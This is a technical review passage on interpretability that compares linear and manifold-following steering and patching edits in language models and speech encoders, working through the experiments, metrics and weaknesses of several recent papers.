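A straight edit to a pretrained language model can fail in two ways. The variable may not lie in any linear subspace, as with the onion code in small recurrent networks, or natural states may fill only a curve within its subspace, so that the straight line between two of them passes through states that no input produces. In the second case, adding a fixed vector or moving only partway from one state to another is risky, but copying all the subspace's coordinates from a real run can still work. Researchers call the set of states that natural inputs produce for a variable its manifold. Several papers compare edits that follow a curved manifold with edits that cut across it. Most of their experiments test movement along straight lines, though some of the papers present the results as evidence against linear encoding.

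### A circle in a plane

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, in a plane within the space of hidden states. Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday, three steps on, is at (−0.90, 0.43). Linear encoding holds because the two coordinates in the plane determine the day. Copying both coordinates from a Thursday run into a Monday run gives the point for Thursday. Copying only the first gives (−0.90, 0), which is inside the circle, in the direction halfway between Thursday and Friday.

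Moving in a straight line from Monday to Thursday is different from copying coordinates:

| Share of the way | Radius on the straight line | Nearest day on the straight line | Nearest day along the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Monday | Monday |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | Monday | Tuesday |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | Tuesday or Wednesday | Tuesday or Wednesday |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | Thursday | Wednesday |
| 1 | 1 | Thursday | Thursday |

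Tuesday and Wednesday take up two-thirds of the arc but only the middle 29 percent of the straight line. Even if the later layers respond only to the angle, the output will seem to jump from Monday to Thursday. If they also respond to the radius, a state at radius 0.22 may produce an answer that no natural state would.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange days and months roughly in circles, and tested whether the models use these circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and fitted a plane in which the hidden state at the starting day's token falls at that day's angle on the circle. They then replaced that state with an average one, except in the plane, where they wrote in another day's point. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly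 as much as patching the whole state did.

They also patched in points that don't correspond to any day, at many angles and distances from the centre. In Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle. No single direction represents the angle, but the plane is still a linear subspace, so these results support patching the plane as a unit. The paper's new title describes this finding better than the original, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The edit replaced the rest of the state with an average, so it didn't test whether the plane's coordinates can be freely combined with the rest of the state from a real run.

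### Choosing the variable before the shape

A curved edit can also work better than a straight one because the researchers picked the wrong variable. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on the moves of Othello games. A nonlinear probe could read the colour of the piece on each square, while a linear probe did poorly. They then adjusted the hidden state by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe gave a different colour, and the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. The experiment seemed to show that the variable was nonlinear and that the model used it.

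Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) revisited the model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes could decode the board state. Edits along the linear directions changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the nonlinear edits had.

The change occurs because a state can linearly encode both who owns a piece and whose turn it is without having a linear direction for black against white. Let *m* be 1 for a piece that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece. Let *t* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A piece is black when *mt* = 1. If we plot *m* against *t*, black pieces are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white pieces are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line separates the two colors.

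The nonlinear probe worked because it could compute the product. The edits controlled the model, but they didn't show that the model needed a nonlinear code for the board. The same doubt applies to any experiment in which a curved edit works better than a straight one.

### Moving between natural states

If a variable has intermediate values, researchers can check whether an edit passes through them. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-token probabilities closely matched that distribution, so the researchers could read its estimates of the mean and spread from its output.

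They averaged the hidden states for nine means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, and found that the averages lay on a curve. The curved edit followed a spline, a smooth curve fitted through given points. The straight edit added a fraction of the difference between the averages at 300 and 700. When the straight edit had moved the output's mean to 500, it had also made the spread much too large. The curved edit kept the spread close to 100. The paper plots both results but gives no summary numbers.

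A linear classifier identified the correct mean out of nine 87 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the layer. Accurate linear decoding therefore doesn't guarantee that moving a representation in a straight line is safe.

The task itself doesn't require a curve. The log-probability of a number $x$ under a normal distribution is $-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Halfway between the distributions with means 300 and 700, the squared terms average to

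$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-300)^2 + (x-700)^2\right] = (x-500)^2 + 200^2$$

The extra $200^2$ is the same for every $x$, so it cancels when the model converts scores into probabilities. This leaves a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original spread. Sarfati and colleagues describe this edit for last-layer states. If the scores were a linear function of those states and the outputs were exactly normal, the straight edit would have worked perfectly. The excess spread must come from the normalisation step just before the scores, or from outputs that are only approximately normal.

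*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". The researchers edited the residual stream at the last token in layer 28 of 32.

To fit the curve, they reduced the states to 64 principal components, averaged them for each answer, and drew a spline through every average. The curved edit moved along the spline from one answer to another in 50 steps. The straight edit moved along the line between the averages at the two ends. They then fitted another spline through the average output distributions for each answer. For each edited output $p$, they found the nearest point $q$ on that spline and computed

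$$d = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It is 0.11 when the natural output gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the edited output gives them 0.5 each. The sum of these distances along a path measures how unnatural the path's outputs are, and the table lists the sums for each task. The last two columns come from another experiment, which the next subsection explains.

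| Task | Averages on the curve | Unnaturalness, curved edit | Unnaturalness, straight edit | $R^2$ of the recovered path | $R^2$ of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 12 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 24 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 91 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight edits produced the jump expected from the circle example. Probability moved between distant answers without passing through the ones in between. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens together sometimes had more probability than any single answer. The curved edits moved probability through the answers in order.

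### How much of the gain comes from the curve

The curved edits used much more information than the straight ones. Between ages 36 and 91, the spline passes through 54 measured averages, while the straight edit uses only the two at the ends. In the experiment with random numbers, the fitted averages included one for the target mean of 500. At each average, the curved edit amounts to patching in a typical natural state, so we expect a fairly natural output there whatever the shape of the path between averages.

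A fairer test would leave some averages out when fitting the curve and check the edit at those values. Another would compare the curve with straight segments joining neighbouring averages, which use the same information without assuming a smooth curve. Both comparisons lack these controls. The results are good evidence against a single straight line across the whole range, but much weaker evidence for the particular curves.

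In Llama 3.1 8B, the straight baseline also replaced more of the state than the curved edit did. The curved edit changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the base state, while the straight edit replaced the entire state. The two edits therefore give different results even at the endpoints, where the shape of the path has no effect. On average, the straight edits were 2.8 times as unnatural as the curved ones, and some of that gap may come from replacing more of the state. The jumps between distant answers are harder to explain this way, since they follow from the geometry.

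Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, without giving the edit the averages in between. They chose a path through natural outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it, starting the search from the straight line. On all four tasks, the recovered path lay closer to the fitted curve than the straight line did. The $R^2$ in the table is 1 if a path lies exactly on the curve. It does not measure movement in directions that the curve does not occupy, so a path with a high $R^2$ could still leave the natural states in those directions.

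On three of the four tasks, the search also penalised states whose length differed from a value interpolated between the lengths at the two ends. States on a straight line are never longer than this value and are usually shorter, so the penalty pushes the path outwards, which by itself favours an arc. The penalty's weight was small. The weekday result is the cleanest of the four because its search had no such penalty, and its $R^2$ was still 0.77, against 0.42 for the line.

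Wurgaft and colleagues added the penalty to keep the search out of a "high-norm shortcut basin", a region where hidden states have unusually large norms but presumably still produce suitable outputs. Natural-looking outputs therefore don't guarantee that the hidden states were natural.

States off a fitted curve aren't always unnatural. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers sorted weekday problems by the number of days to add, from 1 to 20. The average states formed a stack of circles, and when the researchers steered around the first three, the answers became less certain with each circle. A state off one circle may therefore lie on another that harder problems produce.

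### Steering when there are no values in between

A trait such as rudeness has no agreed series of values to draw a curve through. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) learns the curve from examples with and without the trait, using polynomial kernel principal component analysis. This method finds the main directions of variation after expanding the state into products of its activations. For a state (*x*, *y*), the expansion includes *x*², *xy* and *y*², so a straight line in the expanded space can correspond to a curve in the original one.

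The edit has three steps:

1. Map the state into the expanded space and record what is lost in mapping it back.
2. Move it a chosen distance from the average without the trait towards the average with it.
3. Map the result back approximately and restore what was lost.

The baseline adds a multiple of the normalised difference of means to the original state. Raval and colleagues compared the two methods in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows below show the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the trait. The remaining rows show the increase in a score out of 100 that another language model gave to open-ended responses.

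| Trait | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

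The curved edit does better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, the straight edit does better in five, and one is a tie. The abstract's claim that curved steering "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong, especially for open-ended responses from Llama.

The wins may come from adapting the edit to each input rather than from curvature. A step of a given size in the expanded space produces a step in the original space whose length and direction depend on the input, while the baseline gives every input the same vector. Raval and colleagues suggest that this adaptability is likely why their method succeeds. When they clustered the states for corrigibility, they found that the best straight vector for each cluster differed a good deal from the global one.

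That finding suggests another test, steering each cluster with its own straight vector. The table includes only the global straight vector, so it can't distinguish a curved code from several groups of inputs that each need a different straight edit. The comparison also doesn't match the two edits for size. In Phi, the straight edit changed hardly any of the multiple-choice answers, yet it raised the open-ended scores by 61 to 90 points. The strengths that Raval and colleagues tried on the multiple-choice questions may have been too low.

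They also support the case for curvature with a separate measurement. They trained autoencoders, which compress states into a few coordinates and then reconstruct them. For pairs of compressed states, they divided the length of the shortest path, measured by how much the reconstruction changes along it, by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates. They treat a ratio well above 1 as evidence that the space is not flat. But as defined, the ratio also depends on scale. If the reconstruction doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even in a flat space.

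The test on artificial data is more convincing because the researchers controlled the curvature. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere and varied its radius. Straight and curved edits did about equally well on nearly flat patches, but the curved edit stayed much closer to the data as the curvature grew. The curved edit can therefore follow a curve when there is one, but it remains uncertain whether traits in language models have such curves.

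### Changing one property and leaving another alone

An edit that strongly affects its target may also change other things. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects. The paper's findings changed between versions, and the figures here come from the February 2025 revision of the preprint.

The model was BERT, and the task was to fill in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edit should change whether the hidden state represents the subject ("boy") as singular or plural, without changing how it represents the number of the nearby noun ("keys"). To check this, the researchers trained separate probes on other sentences in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent of each other.

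*Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the target property. If $\hat P$ is the probe's distribution after the edit, $P^*$ the intended one, and $\delta$ the total variation distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences), then

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. *Selectivity*, $S$, measures how little the probe for the other noun changed, scaled so that 1 means no change. *Reliability* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

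$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so its reliability is low.

The linear edit is AlterRep, which pushes the state across the boundaries of a series of linear classifiers. The three nonlinear edits use gradients to change the state, within a size limit, until a nonlinear probe gives the intended answer. Two other linear methods are designed to remove the property instead of reversing it. The table gives each method's last-layer scores at its most reliable setting.

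| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, reverses the property | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, reverses it | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, reverses it | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, reverses it | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

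The linear edit did best in the last layer, mainly because it disturbed the other noun less. It was also the most reliable method in layers 10 and 11, but all three nonlinear edits were more reliable in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers, though they say their results don't settle whether the linear representation hypothesis is true.

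Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) published a later version under the same title in December, and its abstract doesn't mention this contrast between layers. They write instead that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions". So the preprint's finding about late layers is not a safe basis for any rule about where linear edits work.

The experimental design limits what can be concluded from either version. AlterRep is the preprint's only linear method that reverses a property, so its losses in earlier layers might reflect that method rather than a nonlinear code. The nonlinear edits are adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Such changes often work on other classifiers too, so an edit could get a high completeness score by changing a second probe's output without changing what BERT uses.

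Running the rest of the model would help to settle this, but in the preprint Canby and colleagues measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb only for last-layer edits. In that layer, more reliable edits generally had a larger effect on the choice. The comparison in layers 1 to 9, where the nonlinear edits did best, relies on probes alone. It is evidence about what a probe can detect after an edit, but not about how the model uses the edited representation, which we would most want to know for the intermediate layers.

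### Is there a nonlinear variable in a pretrained language model?

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in August 2025 that no nonlinear causal variable was known in a pretrained language model. The weekday circle was already public, but it doesn't contradict them, since a patch to the circle's plane can transfer the day. The curves for months, letters and ages don't contradict them either, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted all of these within a 64-dimensional linear subspace. Following the curve matters only for moving between answers.

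Wurgaft and colleagues argue instead that the proper units of causal analysis are positions along the manifold, such as the angle on the circle. An angle is a nonlinear function of the state, so on this view the circle might already count as a nonlinear variable. But then the disagreement is largely about definitions, because both descriptions predict the same result when we copy the whole plane. Wurgaft and colleagues also edit the answer itself, four layers before the end, and leave the intermediate quantities that the model computes on the way to an answer to future work.

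A better place to look for a counterexample is a curved surface that encodes two variables together. Suppose a subspace patch can always change the mean $\mu$ of the inferred normal distribution while leaving its standard deviation $\sigma$ alone. The coordinates in the subspace must then depend only on $\mu$, and the remainder only on $\sigma$. Leaving aside other information in the state, it follows that

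$$h(\mu, \sigma) = a(\mu) + b(\sigma)$$

for some functions $a$ and $b$. Sarfati and colleagues tested a sum of this form. They fitted one curve to states with different means and another to states with different standard deviations, then added the two displacements to predict the average states for new combinations. The predictions missed the real averages. At least for those averages, no subspace patch can exchange the mean perfectly while preserving the spread.

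But the choice of variable matters here as much as it did in Othello. Expanding the exponent of the normal distribution gives

$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,x - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,x^2 - \frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $x$, so it drops out of the probabilities. The other two are linear in $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$. A model could therefore give each of those quantities its own direction and still fail the test for $\mu$ and $\sigma$, because the effect of changing $\mu$ on $\mu/\sigma^2$ depends on $\sigma$. For example, raising the mean from 500 to 700 raises $\mu/\sigma^2$ from 0.05 to 0.07 when the standard deviation is 100, but only from 0.0125 to 0.0175 when it is 200.

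Wurgaft and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on a word grid that Llama 3.1 8B learned from its prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk from square to square. The model's average hidden states for the squares formed a roughly hemispherical sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted sheet moved predictions mostly up or down the grid, and steering along the other moved them mostly sideways. Straight edits made the predictions jump from one endpoint to the other.

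Of these experiments, the grid experiment comes closest to examining a curved code with separately controllable parts. However, the researchers fitted the sheet using the true row and column of every square, and their straight edit moved between whole average states. They did not try to copy the row from one run while keeping the column from another. A bowl-shaped sheet could still have one subspace for rows and another for columns, with the depth of the bowl as the sum of a row part and a column part.

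These later results therefore do not overturn the 2025 statement. To overturn it, researchers would need to fit a subspace for the row, or for some other intermediate variable, and show that patching it fails under every reasonable labelling of that variable. They would also need to show that a curved edit fitted to the same examples succeeds on values left out of the fit.

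## Tests in speech models that work from recorded signals

Steering a language model from Monday to Thursday raised the question of what the intermediate states should mean. Recorded speech has intermediate values because pitch and loudness vary continuously and a consonant can be partly voiced, with the vocal folds vibrating for only part of its duration. An experimenter can therefore apply half an edit and measure whether the sound changes by half as much.

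The word-repetition LSTM received phoneme symbols, but a self-supervised speech encoder learns from recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting the content of masked stretches of sound. Three widely used encoders are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Their first layers convert the waveform into frames, one every 20 milliseconds, and a transformer then combines information across frames. An audio-language model passes a speech encoder's output to a language model, which can answer questions about the recording. A vocoder turns hidden states or a spectrogram (a record of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time) into audible speech.

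Frames make it harder to decide what to patch. One phone, or speech sound, usually lasts several frames. Neighbouring phones overlap, because the tongue and lips start moving towards the next sound before the current one ends. Two recordings of the same sentence rarely have the same timing, so frame 40 may fall in a different phone in each. A patch to one phone's frames can therefore copy part of a neighbouring phone or miss some of the target phone's information.

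### Directions for speech sounds

Speakers make [b] and [p] with the lips and [d] and [t] with the tip of the tongue. In each pair, only the first consonant is voiced. If a speech encoder has a direction for voicing, its states should satisfy

$$r_{[b]} \approx r_{[p]} + \left(r_{[d]} - r_{[t]}\right)$$

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, tested analogies of this kind for 19 phonological features. They used 236 sets of four phones from English recordings and 468 from recordings of 95 other languages. An analogy passed if [d] - [t] + [p] was, on average, more similar to [b] than a random different phone was, but less similar than another recording of [b] was. The table gives the share that passed in each encoder's best layer.

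| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs, from the whole recording | 19% | 19% |
| MFCCs, from the phone's audio alone | 67% | 50% |

MFCCs are a hand-designed summary of the sound's spectrum. Computed from each phone's audio alone, they did better than wav2vec 2.0 on English and better than both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on the other languages. So an encoder can pass many of these tests without having learned anything about phonology.

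The test is also lenient. Since [p] and [d] each resemble [b], their sum may resemble [b] more than a random phone does, even if the voicing difference contributes little. A stricter version compares [b] − [p] with [d] − [t], although far fewer analogies qualify for it. The encoders again did better than the spectral features, but they usually did best in the middle layers, whereas WavLM and HuBERT had done best in the last layer in the main test. The differences do seem to be parallel, but the best layer depends on how we measure them.

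Overlapping sounds need more than one direction per feature. If a frame used the same voicing vector for the current phone and the previous one, a voiced phone after a voiceless one would add the same vector as a voiceless phone after a voiced one, and the sum would not show which phone was voiced.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for separate directions. They first repeated the analogy test using only the middle frame of each phone, and it worked about as well as averaging all the phone's frames. In later layers, that single frame also supported analogies about the phones immediately before and after it. In WavLM, frames from the adjacent phones carried information about the central phone, though frames two phones away carried almost none. A patch confined to one phone's frames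 would leave the information about that phone in the adjacent frames unchanged.

They then computed separate voicing vectors for the previous, current and next phones. The vector for the previous phone, for example, is the average frame that follows a voiced phone minus the average frame that follows a voiceless one. They report that the three vectors occupy orthogonal subspaces in WavLM's final layer.

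This is evidence for linear encoding with a different subspace for each relative position, unlike the onion code, which reuses the same directions at a smaller scale. But two random directions in a state with 1,024 activations typically have a cosine of about ±0.03, so near-orthogonality could arise by chance. The result rules out a shared voicing direction, but it does not show that the model learned to separate the positions. Geometry alone also cannot show that the positions can be freely recombined, because later computation might still mishandle a frame that combined one recording's previous phone with another's current phone.

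### Scaling the voicing vector

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues edited the states and listened to the result. For each of eight features, they computed a vector $v$ as the difference of means between phones with and without it. They then added a multiple of $v$ to every frame $R_t$ of one phone in WavLM's final layer:

$$\tilde R_t = R_t + \lambda v$$

They trained a vocoder on WavLM's states to turn the edited frames back into sound. They edited and resynthesized 3,000 utterances per vector in each of the two datasets, choosing $\lambda$ at random between −5 and 5. An edit at $\lambda = 1$ adds the full difference between the two averages, so about four-fifths of the edits were larger than that difference.

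The measure of voicing was the sound's average frequency, weighted by amplitude, which falls when the vocal folds add low-frequency energy. Increasing $\lambda$ lowered this average smoothly instead of switching voicing on at some threshold. In an example with [b], a larger $\lambda$ made the vocal folds start vibrating earlier, and at high values they were already vibrating while the lips were closed. For all eight features, the acoustic measurement changed in the predicted direction, in English and the other languages.

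These results support a graded response, which is a weaker claim than a linear one. Choi and colleagues summarised each curve with a rank correlation, which depends only on order, so outputs of 1, 2 and 3 have the same perfect rank correlation with $\lambda$ as outputs of 1, 10 and 11. They describe the changes as monotonic "but not necessarily linear". For consonants that were already voiced, adding more of the vector had little further effect. Some of this saturation is physical, because a fully voiced consonant can't become much more voiced.

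The experiment also does not test additivity, because it scales one vector at a time. The vectors for nasality, sonority and voicing point in similar directions, because nasal consonants are all sonorants and sonorants are nearly always voiced. Adding the nasal vector therefore also adds some of the voicing vector. A vector from one pair of phones, such as [b] and [p], typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector from all the consonants, so the equation with four consonants simplifies the vector that the researchers scaled.

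English has no front rounded vowel like the one in the French word "tu", so adding the rounding vector to the English front vowel [i] tests whether features recombine freely. When the researchers did this, the resonances of the sound dropped, as they do when a speaker rounds the lips, and the vocoder still produced a sensible sound.

### The vocoder is a second network

That sensible sound may be due more to the vocoder than to WavLM. The edit was in WavLM's final layer, so only the vocoder processed it. The vocoder is a nonlinear network that the researchers trained separately and chose partly because it is robust to unusual inputs.

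A vocoder's tolerance of out-of-range values can mislead us. Suppose a vocoder was trained only on values of a coordinate between −2 and 2 and treats anything above 2 as 2. Edits that set the coordinate to 2, 5 and 10 then produce the same ordinary voice, so we cannot tell from the recording that two of the states were far outside the natural range. If we plotted the sound against the size of the edit, we would see a plateau and might wrongly attribute it to the encoder.

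Choi and colleagues included two useful controls. Resynthesis without an edit ($\lambda = 0$) left the acoustic measurements almost unchanged, so the vocoder didn't distort ordinary speech much. Vectors computed from MFCCs gave little or no control over the sound, so a vocoder doesn't make every kind of vector work. Neither control tests how the vocoder treats unnatural WavLM states. A further test could run the edited speech back through WavLM and compare the new state with the edited one. A large difference would mean that the vocoder had produced a more familiar sound instead of one that matched the edited state.

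Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, pushed a vocoder far enough to make it fail. They worked with layer six of WavLM and approximated its states as a product:

$$X \approx CS$$

Each row of $C$ has 64 numbers describing the content of one frame, and the matrix $S$ describes the speaker. The researchers looked for content dimensions that tracked pitch or loudness from frame to frame, and for directions of variation among 1,596 speakers that tracked the same properties from person to person. They then shifted one content dimension, one speaker dimension or both, multiplied $C$ and $S$ again, and ran the vocoder.

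| What they shifted | Range of average pitch | Range of average loudness |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker dimension | 100–250 Hz | 50–65 dB |
| One content dimension | 100–300 Hz | 20–85 dB |
| Both | 70–340 Hz | 2–85 dB |

The content dimension for pitch predicted pitch poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.375, compared with more than 0.58 for the speaker dimension. Yet shifting the content dimension changed the pitch over at least as wide a range as shifting the speaker dimension. As with the least squares probes of Emneby and colleagues, decoding accuracy did not reliably predict the effect of an edit.

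As the researchers pushed the content dimension below its usual value in a low-pitched recording, the measured pitch levelled off, then suddenly rose once they went past five standard deviations. They attribute the rise to noise that the vocoder adds when its input is too unusual. The experiment can't show how much of the levelling comes from WavLM's encoding and how much from the vocoder.

Loudness responded linearly to the speaker dimension, but only over a range of 15 decibels and only when measured in decibels. A 20-decibel increase multiplies amplitude by ten, so a straight line in decibels is an exponential curve in amplitude.

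The joint edits are not a clean test of additivity either. If $A$ is the change to the content and $B$ the change to the speaker, the edited state is

$$(C+A)(S+B) = CS + AS + CB + AB$$

The last term appears only when both change, so the two edits interact before the vocoder runs. The edit strengths may also differ between the separate and joint experiments. For the low-pitched example, the paper reports that the vocoder fails below −5 in one experiment and below −0.4 in the other.

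Janse van Rensburg and colleagues conclude that these edits leave the words intact because the edited speech sounded good to them within reasonable limits. They don't report a transcription test or edits along random directions. The evidence that a few linear dimensions control pitch and loudness is good, but it is weaker for the claim that they control nothing else, since the speaker dimension for pitch also changed whether the voice sounded male or female.

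Both studies skip the encoder's later layers. The second study's vocoder takes its input from layer six of 24, so the remaining 18 layers never process the edit. The experiments show that a separate network can recover these properties from linear directions in the state, but not that WavLM uses those directions for its own predictions.

### Pushing an audio-language model towards an answer

An audio-language model avoids the vocoder problem because its later layers process the edit and turn it into a written answer. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, used four such models to study prosody (the melody, timing and loudness of speech). Their recordings had the same or nearly the same words but differed in delivery, such as a question and a statement, or happy and sad versions of one sentence.

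The models' outputs often did not reflect differences that were present in their hidden states. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio labeled every recording a statement, although a linear probe on a late layer perfectly separated its hidden states for questions and statements.

To test whether those states affected the answer, Peng and Nuchged took the difference of means between the two classes, $d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, and added $\alpha d$ to the state at the position where the model chooses its answer. In all 18 combinations of model and contrast, the model shifted towards the expected answer as $\alpha$ grew. They also patched in the whole state at the same position from a recording of the opposite class, which again shifted the answer as expected.

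These two experiments together make a test of linear response, though Peng and Nuchged don't present them as one. If the output has the same gradient $w$ at every state, the average effect of the whole-state patches is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^\top(h_s - h_b)\right] = w^\top(\mu^+ - \mu^-) = w^\top d$$

Adding $d$ once has the same effect, so the slope for the added vector should match the average whole-state effect. The table compares the two, in log odds, for the combinations with questions and statements and for one of the two emotion datasets.

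| Model | Contrast | Slope for the added vector (95% interval) | Whole-state effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Statement to question | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.45) | 1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Sad to happy | 1.76 (1.07 to 2.44) | 3.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Neutral to angry | 2.01 (1.31 to 2.71) | 3.37 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Statement to question | 1.84 (1.28 to 2.41) | 1.69 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Sad to happy | 0.64 (0.52 to 0.75) | 1.00 |
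| Phi-4-multimodal | Neutral to angry | 0.48 (0.40 to 0.57) | 0.54 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | Statement to question | 2.26 (1.71 to 2.81) | 1.59 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | Sad to happy | 3.20 (1.79 to 4.61) | 8.17 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | Neutral to angry | 2.57 (0.50 to 4.64) | 7.95 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Statement to question | 0.29 (0.28 to 0.30) | 7.15 |

A linear response is a reasonable approximation for questions and statements in Qwen and Phi-4. It seems less reasonable for emotions in Audio-Flamingo-3, where the whole-state patch has about three times the effect of the added vector. The wide intervals there also suggest a nonlinear response, because each interval comes from fitting a line to average answers at different strengths and is wide when those averages don't lie on a line.

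DeSTA's narrow interval means that its response along $d$ is almost perfectly straight, yet a whole-state patch has about 25 times the effect. Even adding $8d$, the largest edit tested, should shift the log odds by only about 2.3. Small differences in recordings or prompts could explain the minor gaps in the table but are unlikely to explain this one. Either the model responds very differently to real question states than to statement states with $d$ added, or the two set-ups differed in more than the edit. Testing only whether the response to $d$ was straight would not have revealed this problem.

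Another edit did make DeSTA answer "question". Peng and Nuchged trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's states and shifted a small set of its features towards their usual values for questions. The share of questions that DeSTA identified rose from 3 to 100 percent. This edit also adds to the state along fixed directions, so the failure of $d$ isn't evidence against linear edits in general. But the researchers chose the features for their estimated effect on the answer, so we would expect this edit to have a larger effect than the difference of means.

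In Qwen, adding $2d$ raised the share of angry recordings that the model called angry from 37 to 100 percent. But the same vector goes into every recording, so it also pushes neutral ones towards "angry", and at high strengths the model called some of them angry too. Peng and Nuchged therefore describe the effect as a bias towards one answer rather than a selective correction. If the model's response were perfectly linear, the vector would raise every recording's score by the same amount and couldn't make the model any better at telling the two emotions apart.

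Patching the answer position in the first layer, as a control, had almost no effect. The late states therefore influence the answer, and in some models the influence is roughly linear. As with steering towards refusal, control over the answer doesn't show that prosody occupies one linear subspace.

### Subspaces that hold the answer

Omni models accept images as well as sound and text. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, gave three of them the same multiple-choice questions with the evidence as audio or as an image, and sometimes a model's answer differed between the two. Cho and Park fitted a three-dimensional subspace that predicts which letter the model chooses, and a perpendicular two-dimensional one that predicts whether the two answers will disagree.

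Shifting the state within the answer subspace about three-quarters of the way through the model changed 83 to 100 percent of the answers at the largest shifts, depending on the model and task. Shifts in the disagreement subspace at the same depth had no more effect than shifts in a random two-dimensional subspace. The same shift changed at most 3 percent of answers when it came before the model's answer was decodable.

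The next test used questions on which the model gave the same answer for sound and image. Shifting the answer subspace for only one of the two made the answers differ in 77 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 25 percent when both were shifted.

Cho and Park scaled the shift in each subspace to the natural spread of states there. In one case, one standard deviation was 7.24 in the answer subspace and 0.84 in the disagreement subspace, a difference of almost nine times. This is a sensible way to test whether the variation that normally occurs in each subspace matters, but it doesn't show whether the model would also ignore a shift of 7.24 in the disagreement subspace.

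The answer subspace is evidence that the model linearly encodes its choice of letter, a variable that has little to do with sound. When Cho and Park reassigned the answers to different letters, the subspace followed the newly chosen letter 95 to 99 percent of the time. The model has to produce a letter whatever the evidence was, and the experiment doesn't test how the model represents the recording from which it worked out that choice.

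### Patching between spoken and imagined sentences

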